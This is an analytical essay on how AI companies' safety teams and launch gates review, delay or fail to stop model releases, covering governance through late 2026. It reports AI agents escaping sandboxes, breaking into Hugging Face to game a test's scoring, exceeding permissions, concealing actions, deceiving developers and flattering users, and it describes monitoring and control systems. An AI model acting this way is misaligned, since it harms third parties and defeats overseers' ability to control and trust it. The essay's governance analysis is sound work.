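During research, OpenAI runs the model on computers cut off from the internet. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and whether people can monitor it. One test replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would have acted. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alarms that monitoring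 raised during staff use.

Those alarms are valuable because they come from the model's behaviour over weeks of real work. Nobody had to volunteer them, and the people who want to launch the model did not select them. If the chatbot's makers had used it themselves for a month and reviewers could read the logs, the reviewers would have seen employees trying to say goodnight to it.

It is less clear who can block a model. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The group's power to check decisions is weaker than a power to refuse them, and "may" allows some decisions to go ahead without the group's review.

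OpenAI's monitoring can find problems without a report from the people running a project. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Such a system also needs a definition of what counts as a violation. Internet contact from a sealed computer is easy to define, but the system would flag pleading with a teenager only if somebody had thought to look for it.

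The company now has a central "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if the Control Room breaks down, which engineers call failing closed. OpenAI's launch rules have no equivalent, since leadership can go ahead without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI also wants a check on training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and feedback. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules at the time. A safety case reverses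 the usual burden of proof because the team has to show that continuing is safe, and missing evidence counts against it, whereas a blank on an intake form usually counts in the team's favour.

Anthropic has chosen a simpler check, a fixed delay. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a pledge by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into making future models more capable. This gives researchers time to study the model before it helps to build the next one. The delay requires no intake form or committee, so nobody can avoid it by omitting information. But it ends whether or not the researchers have understood what they found, so somebody still needs the authority to extend it if they discover something alarming on day 13.

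### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, gave the final decision on a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes sure the company follows the policy. They judged whether the model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards were good enough to release it.

On paper, this gives a safety officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because the officer takes part in the decision. But a joint decision gives the officer a veto only if the chief executive cannot go ahead when the two disagree. An officer whose job depends on the chief executive may also hesitate to disagree openly.

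The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave a group, rather than one executive, the power to refuse a launch. When a model reached a capability level the framework defined as critical, the company had to write a safety case, and general release could follow only after an appropriate governance body found the case adequate. The framework listed several councils as examples of such a body but did not specify which would decide on a given model. A company that can choose the council after seeing the safety case may be tempted to pick a more agreeable one, although nothing suggests that Google DeepMind has done so.

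OpenAI describes most clearly who decides, naming the chief executive. Google DeepMind's rules contain the strongest formal veto but are vaguer about who holds it. A score for how clear a company's rules are would be a poor guide to how independent its reviewers are, and vice versa.

### How outside assessors rate the written rules

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, found that these policies typically include an intention to have internal and external oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such intentions commit a company to do. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

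Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this combined best score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

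Banks often have an executive risk officer whose job is to challenge the people taking the risks. Anthropic scored 75% for having one. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detail, and the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for internal audit, in which staff outside the process check whether people are following it. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about drastic steps like pausing development.

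Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company's framework can score higher or lower than its conduct would merit. They also acknowledge that they looked more at whether a commitment was present than at its quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Their standard is demanding, since it comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The scores are best read as a measure of what an outsider could hold each company to.

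Some of the rules have changed since the assessment. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and TIME reported that the company had dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. An officer who shares in a decision has less influence when the policy gives fewer grounds for stopping. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI left decision rights unchanged but addressed one of the assessors' complaints, that companies weaken their commitments without explaining why. It promises to publish a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

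The assessors scored most companies close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified dangers, because the companies' frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Reviewers at such a company may have good tests for the listed risks and the authority to act on the results, but for any other risk they depend on a colleague noticing it and deciding to tell them.

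## When have launch gates held, and when have they been bypassed?

Only actual launch decisions show whether people use the authority that written rules give them to stop a launch. Few of these decisions become public, but since 2022 journalists and the companies themselves have described several in enough detail to establish who knew about a risk, whether the reviewers heard about it, and who made the decision.

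### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on some users in India without the board's approval. Some of the results these users saw came from an early version of GPT-4, which was still months from release.

Kevin Roose reported this in *The New York Times* in June 2024, after interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand, but said the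 board had approved it later.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test through any formal channel either. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), nobody mentioned it during a six-hour board meeting, and an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway afterward and asked about it.

Nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board for approval, so there was no decision to overrule. Microsoft's engineers could put the model in front of users without that approval, so the gate worked only if they remembered the rule and followed it. A company can make such a rule harder to bypass by building it into its release software, so that a new model cannot answer outside users until reviewers approve it. Someone would still have to decide whether a small test counts as a release.

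Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 and says that this time it had approval. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Complaints from the earlier test in India might have warned the reviewers, but a team that runs a test without telling its reviewers has no obligation to show them the results.

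### Bard

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and its Responsible Innovation team checked projects against them. Current and former employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that the team's review was mandatory for work on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, but that ethics reviews were voluntary for most other products. The team was therefore closer to a consultancy than a gatekeeper for much of what the company made.

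The success of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 put Google under pressure to release a rival. In January 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Google was pushing its ethics reviewers to approve AI products faster, through a programme called the Green Lane. Two months later, two members of the Responsible Innovation team assessed Bard, Google's new chatbot. They thought it made false and dangerous statements, and they recommended against launching it in their risk assessment.

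Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the same newspaper that, according to their sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had left out. She also said that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' job to say whether it should go ahead. Google opened Bard to a limited number of people in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023.

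In both accounts, Gennai edited the assessment. They differ on whether her edits made the risks look smaller, which nobody can judge without seeing both versions. Her description of the rules for experiments matters more for judging the gate. If it was correct, the reviewers had no power to refuse Bard, and Google's executives could have launched it regardless of the assessment. If it was wrong, the head of the review team removed a refusal before any executive had to respond to it.

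Google employees who tried Bard before its launch reported its risks in writing, but the launch went ahead. In comments obtained by Bloomberg, one employee called it "a pathological liar", and another warned that its advice on scuba diving could seriously injure or kill someone.

Internal debates may have made Google's launch of Bard more cautious. The company told *The New York Times* that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of them, and the waiting list and warning label probably prevented some harm. But Google was also relaxing other standards. Bloomberg reported that Gennai had told colleagues that products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Because there is no agreed pass mark for fairness, a company in a hurry can lower its own without breaking any rule.

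In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team, which Gennai no longer led, and moving part of it into trust and safety. Google said the change would strengthen and expand the work. That is plausible, because trust and safety staff deal with live products every day. The split came ten months after Bard's launch, and the timing alone is not enough to link it to the dispute.

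### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

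A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had gone through the normal checks. Automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, people with the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and the company had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

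The testers' unease may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* in November 2025 that a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had tried the new version. One member said it had seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But the new version had also made users more likely to come back, and that outweighed the team's concerns.

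The A/B test could not have settled the question, because people often enjoy flattery, and a model that flatters them will do well in a test of whether they like it. A larger test would only have made the misleading result more certain. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly training the model on users' approval and then using their approval to check it.

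Here the people who noticed the problem did tell those who could delay the launch. No safety team formally refused, and OpenAI went ahead because it gave more weight to the numbers than to the testers' impressions. The company then changed its launch rules, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good.

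This change would let someone who had noticed the companion chatbot's pleading ask for a delay without a metric. It would not give her the final decision, and it only helps if somebody has talked to the chatbot long enough to form an impression.

In the Indian test, Bard and the GPT-4o update, the companies also treated a release to real users as less than a full launch. Microsoft was running a small test, Google called Bard an experiment, and OpenAI did not announce its update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. If a gate applies only to launches, product teams have a reason to call their releases something else.

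### Harm before a launch

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

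A launch review could not have prevented this harm, which came from an evaluation rather than a launch. Launch reviewers get their evidence from evaluations of this kind. A company that tests dangerous abilities more thoroughly will make better launch decisions, but it may also run more tests that can go wrong.

OpenAI's written rules required safeguards during development in one case, when a model reached "Critical", the highest danger level in the *Preparedness Framework*. This rule applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. But OpenAI did not place a model at that level until 1 September 2026, about six weeks after the July break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

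Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that, by early September, Anthropic had become the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in some of its training over such attacks. OpenAI has since introduced checks before staff can use a model, and it wants safety documentation before training continues. Both measures are aimed at the period before launch.

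People outside the company may also be slow to learn of harm done before a launch. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data, and that the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. An internal test has no users to complain, as the Indian users of a launched product did, so the people it harms may have to wait for the developer to tell them.

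### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public example of a company stopping its own product came two months later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the model. The company confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

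Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the model had used outside tools and services beyond its assigned task without asking a human, and had tried to hide what it had or had not done.

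A person supervising an agent can correct it for exceeding its instructions if its report is honest, but if the agent also conceals what it did, the supervisor has to find out from some other record. A reviewer who depends on a product manager's intake form has a similar problem.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the *Journal*. The fact that a safety executive explained it suggests that her staff's findings carried weight. But the final decision was up to the company's leaders, and as far as outsiders can tell, they chose to act on those findings.

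OpenAI had reasons not to hold the model back. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and it might have announced the model there. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response. He also expects sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt that makes the technology look powerful, but answers that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems, which OpenAI must have noticed. These drawbacks make it more likely that the company's concern was genuine.

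The decision also fits the rule OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o update, under which deception can be a reason to block a launch. But the testers had stronger evidence in 2026, when two evaluations produced poor results, than in 2025, when they had an impression that something was off. It is hard to know whether OpenAI had become more willing to listen to its testers or was convinced by the numbers. Incidents involving its own agents over the summer probably also made a warning about unauthorised actions harder to dismiss.

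One weakness of comparing a model with its predecessor is that the predecessor may also be dangerous. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. According to Jackson's summary, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

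So OpenAI's launch process passed a model with serious faults and then stopped the next one for being worse. If a company judges each model mainly against the one before, every fault it releases becomes part of the standard for the next launch, much as NASA's engineers came to treat damaged seals as normal. Jain's comparison does not rule out that OpenAI also has absolute limits for deception.

OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while working on the faults. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next release, is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. A gate that only delays a product can still be worth having, as long as the developer uses the time to fix the problem.

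Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one making it. He argues that a company that profits from having the best model on the market will sometimes judge wrongly, and that less careful competitors may not stop at all. He wants governments to assess models before release. A government assessor would not share OpenAI's interest in launching, but would still need evidence from inside the company, since OpenAI's own staff found the faults in this case.

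### Gemini 4 Argon

Two days after OpenAI shelved its model, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) presented this as a safety decision, but Google's own announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon".

Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a very limited group of testers who worked on cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google planned to widen access to its highest-paying subscribers once it was convinced the model was robust enough. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that paying developers would be among the next to get access, and that Google gave no date for a general launch.

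A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. If defenders get it first, they have a chance to repair some flaws before attackers can use it. The staged release also lets the company see how a few hundred careful people use the model before millions of others try it.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post about the model that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could now use it. The restriction had lasted 13 days. That gave Google time to learn something from the first testers, but many organisations take longer to install a security update, so the defenders' head start was modest.

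It is hard to say whether this gate held, because Google never presented the restriction as a refusal. Schenck's account fits either a safety council that insisted on the delay or executives who had planned a staged launch all along. Google DeepMind's written framework gives a governance body power over the release of its most dangerous models. To find out whether the body used that power here, one would need to know what it asked for and whether anything changed between 30 September and 13 October.

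### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry had to improve its models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

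Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so this delay affected a model that did not yet exist. The release pause keeps finished models from the public but does not by itself keep employees from using them.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report on how Anthropic planned to use the six-week delay. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving and running models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They were assigned to repair security flaws, build restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and clean up training data. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time.

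Anthropic does not seem to have delayed training because of a failed safety test. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the delay was not a response to any security incident or to a credible concern about one. Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The decision therefore looks like a choice by executives rather than a refusal by a safety team, although safety staff may well have argued for it in private.

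Anthropic dropped its pledge on training earlier in the year. It argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A limited delay is consistent with that argument, since Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

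Some critics doubt that the six-week training delay will achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modeled the delay's effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the model, it postponed dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The main reason is that research continues in the meantime, so the company starts the postponed training run with better methods.

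Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, though such forecasts are uncertain. The figure also leaves out what 100 additional people might achieve in safety and security. If they protect the company's models from theft, for example, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. It predicts that if the company kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

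Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had joined the stock market less than two weeks before. Investors may have admired the caution or expected the pause to be short. When it announced the pause, Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, so it had to satisfy them as well as investors.

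In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team worried that, without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that chief executive Dario Amodei learned of their concern from a Slack message a few days before the planned release. Anthropic released the model on 24 February with its standard safeguards, after concluding that it had not crossed the threshold for stronger ones. The warning went directly to the person who could stop the launch, with no intake form or intermediary who might have softened it. That route works in a company where the chief executive reads such messages and safety staff are senior enough to send them.

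As of early December 2026, Anthropic's release pause is only a few days old. It will be harder to maintain if a competitor releases a better model before the pause ends.

### The launches that nobody hears about

None of these episodes shows a safety team stopping a launch that the company's executives wanted. Such cases may be rare, but outsiders are also especially unlikely to learn about them. Staff who win an argument have no reason to call a journalist, and a company has little to gain from announcing that it nearly released something dangerous.

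Successful refusals occasionally become public. In September 2021, the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM told Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters about projects their companies had turned down or restricted. Google's cloud division had spent weeks discussing whether to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, then declined. Google had also blocked new features that would have analysed people's emotions. Because these products never reached customers, few people outside the companies would have known about the proposals without the interviews.

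The Responsible Innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. The Bard review became famous because people who disagreed with the outcome talked about it. That review doesn't show whether the others included dozens that improved products or hundreds of approvals that nobody examined closely.

The newer cases are unrepresentative in a different way, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described their own restraint in public while competing to look responsible. Bypassed reviews that led to no visible harm would not appear in the record, nor would products that teams dropped after a reviewer privately raised concerns. Nobody can therefore use the published episodes to calculate how often gates hold.

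| Episode | Who knew of the risk? | Did it reach the gate? | Who decided? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Users who complained about Bing | Not before the test | Microsoft, without the joint board | A wider launch in February 2023 |
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers and many staff testers | Yes, but the team's director edited the assessment | Google's executives | A limited public release |
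| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | Yes, as an impression without a metric | OpenAI, relying on user tests | Withdrawal within days and a new launch rule |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unclear | No, because there was no launch | Nobody, as no launch was planned | Training pauses and earlier checks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety researchers | Yes, with test results | OpenAI's leaders, citing those results | GPT-6.2 seven weeks later |
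| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google, before release | Unclear | Google; the role of its safety councils is unclear | General access after 13 days |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Anthropic's leaders, as a general concern | No known refusal of a particular model | The chief executive | Still in force in early December |

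## What protects a team that stands in the way of a launch?

Executives who dislike a responsible AI team's answers can weaken the team without overruling it. They control its budget, staff, manager and remit, and can change any of these while leaving its name and written powers the same.

### Weakening a team without closing it

Advisers are the easiest to weaken because products can launch without their approval. A hiring freeze can be enough. Suppose four advisers have 640 working hours a month between them and 20 products to review, or 32 hours per product. If the product teams grow and the number of products rises to 80 while the advisers can't hire, each product gets eight hours. The advisers' budget is intact, but they no longer have time to do much more than read slides.

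An embedded specialist works for the head of a product group, who can assign her other work. The head of the chatbot group might have her spend a quarter preparing documents for a launch in Brazil instead of reading conversation logs. Microsoft reassigned specialists on a larger scale in 2022, moving most of its Ethics and Society team to other parts of the company.

A gatekeeper's refusal is harder to ignore, which gives executives a stronger reason to change the gatekeeper. They can appoint a director who approves more readily, or put the reviewers under an executive responsible for sales. They can also keep the veto but narrow what it covers, for example by exempting updates to approved products. The committee would then have no chance to refuse an update that brings back the chatbot's pleading.

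All of these changes can have innocent reasons. Companies cut budgets in bad years and reorganise constantly, as James found when he had three bosses during one internship. This makes it hard to prove that a company weakened a team because of its findings, but the team is weaker whether or not anyone intended it.

### Teams that companies closed

| Team | Closed | Size or resources | Company's explanation | What happened to the work |
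|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's META team | November 2022 | Small; one member kept a job | Losses across the company | No announced successor |
| Meta's Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Undisclosed | Moving staff closer to products | Most joined the generative AI group, others AI infrastructure |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | A promised 20% of computing power | Spreading the work across research | A co-founder took charge of it and left in August |
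| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Undisclosed | None beyond its head's departure | Economic research went to the chief economist, and other staff to various teams |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | Six or seven people | Routine reorganisation | Members joined other teams, and the head became "chief futurist" |

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team had published evidence against the company's own products, including a 2021 finding that its photo-cropping software slightly favoured women and white people. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and dismissed about half the staff a week later. CNBC reported that all but one member of the ethics team lost their jobs. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day, which explains deep cuts but not why this team lost a much larger share of its staff than the company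 as a whole.

Meta's Responsible AI team was already weak when the company split it up. Business Insider had reported earlier in 2023 that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with stakeholders before it could act on its ideas. Meta had broken up a separate team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. That team's roughly two dozen engineers and ethicists examined new products for possible harm.

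OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune, citing about half a dozen sources, reported that the team never received close to that much and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

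OpenAI's promise of computing power would have lost much of its value even if the company had kept it, because the amount was fixed. If the company's total doubled every year, an amount equal to 20% of it in 2023 would be only 2.5% in 2026. A team that wants a stable share of a growing company's computing power has to ask for a percentage of the current total.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that no frontier developer was ready. He worked with the head of the Mission Alignment team to hand over some of his projects, and OpenAI disbanded that team 16 months later. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this account.

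Meta and OpenAI mostly said the work would continue elsewhere, as Microsoft had. That may be true, and it would be easy to check if the companies published how much time the former members still spend on the work and who outside their new groups reads their findings. The closures suggest that executives can end such a team whenever they like. They are poor evidence that companies punish teams for refusing a launch, because as far as I can tell from the public record, none of these teams had the power to refuse one.

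### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated company protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three published a letter denying this. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

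*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that its work required a high degree of trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

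Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work. OpenAI also has good reasons to keep some information, such as unrepaired security flaws, from outsiders. To settle the dispute, an independent person would need information the public doesn't have: the policy, the messages, and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way for sharing similar material with, say, a supplier.

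The three also said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged others at OpenAI from disagreeing openly. They are not neutral witnesses and no longer work there, but their fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Morrison and Milliken found that employees may connect an objection with a later setback even when the two are unrelated, and OpenAI has told its remaining staff very little in public about what separated acceptable conduct from grounds for dismissal.

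This matters for outside evaluation because an evaluator learns a lot from employees. If employees worry that an informal remark could get them fired, they may send only documents that a lawyer has cleared, and the evaluator will have to depend on the company's own account. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may tell an evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal over such a conversation.

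### Two resignations

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

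Both men chose to leave, so their departures are not evidence of retaliation, and neither dispute was about contact with an outside evaluator. Two resignations are also weak evidence of what thousands of employees think. Robinson's criticism deserves some attention because his job involved safety reports, which outsiders rely on to learn what a company found in its tests. But it is one person's judgement of the company's culture, and OpenAI disagrees with it.

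People who resign can speak more freely, but they lose access to test results and meetings. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, which deprives it of its most effective critics. A responsible AI team that loses its most worried members may become easier to manage, even if nobody meant to weaken it.

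### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk work into three lines of defence. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and run products, and who own the risks their work creates. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines.

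An embedded specialist who reports to the head of a product group belongs to the first line of defence, whatever her title, while central advisers and gatekeepers belong to the second. None of the three models includes internal audit, which was also missing from most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

Schuett argues that the three lines model can reveal risks that nobody is covering and give directors information that does not come from management, but he acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for it. Many banks had some version of the model before the financial crisis of 2008. It is still useful for working out where each protection would go and whom it would protect.

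**A reporting line to the board** would let the head of the second line report to the directors without going through the chief executive. OpenAI has part of this arrangement. In September 2024 it said its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, later confirmed this power to the Associated Press but would not say whether the committee had ever used it. Directors usually meet a few times a year, so the head of a safety team also needs a way to reach them within days. The head also needs to be able to talk to them without executives in the room.

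A separate budget would help the second and third lines most. The company's board could set it and require its own consent for any cut. Meta went further with its Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a member of the Oversight Board to assess what oversight of AI would require. A trust keeps the funder from taking the money back, but the money runs out. Meta added $150 million in 2022, and a body that needs a new contribution every few years has some reason to care what its funder thinks.

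European law already protects some people from removal. A bank in the EU may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company may not dismiss its data protection officer for doing that job. It can still dismiss the officer for other reasons, so the two sides may dispute the real reason, as happened at OpenAI. Protecting the head of a team also does little for her staff. An executive who cannot remove the head of a launch committee may be able to reassign everyone who runs its tests.

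A protected channel for concerns lets people in the first line go around their managers. Concerns should go to internal audit or a board committee, because people who raise them aren't protected if the product manager receives them. The engineer whose manager threatened to fire him over the insurance coordinates might have used such a channel. Anonymity is harder to provide in a small team. If only three people worked with an outside evaluator, for example, the product manager would know that a complaint about that work probably came from one of them.

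An outside auditor is not part of the three lines, so executives cannot reassign the auditor. But they may choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide what the audit covers. An auditor who can inspect only the documents the company supplies is limited in much the same way as a committee that relies on an intake form.

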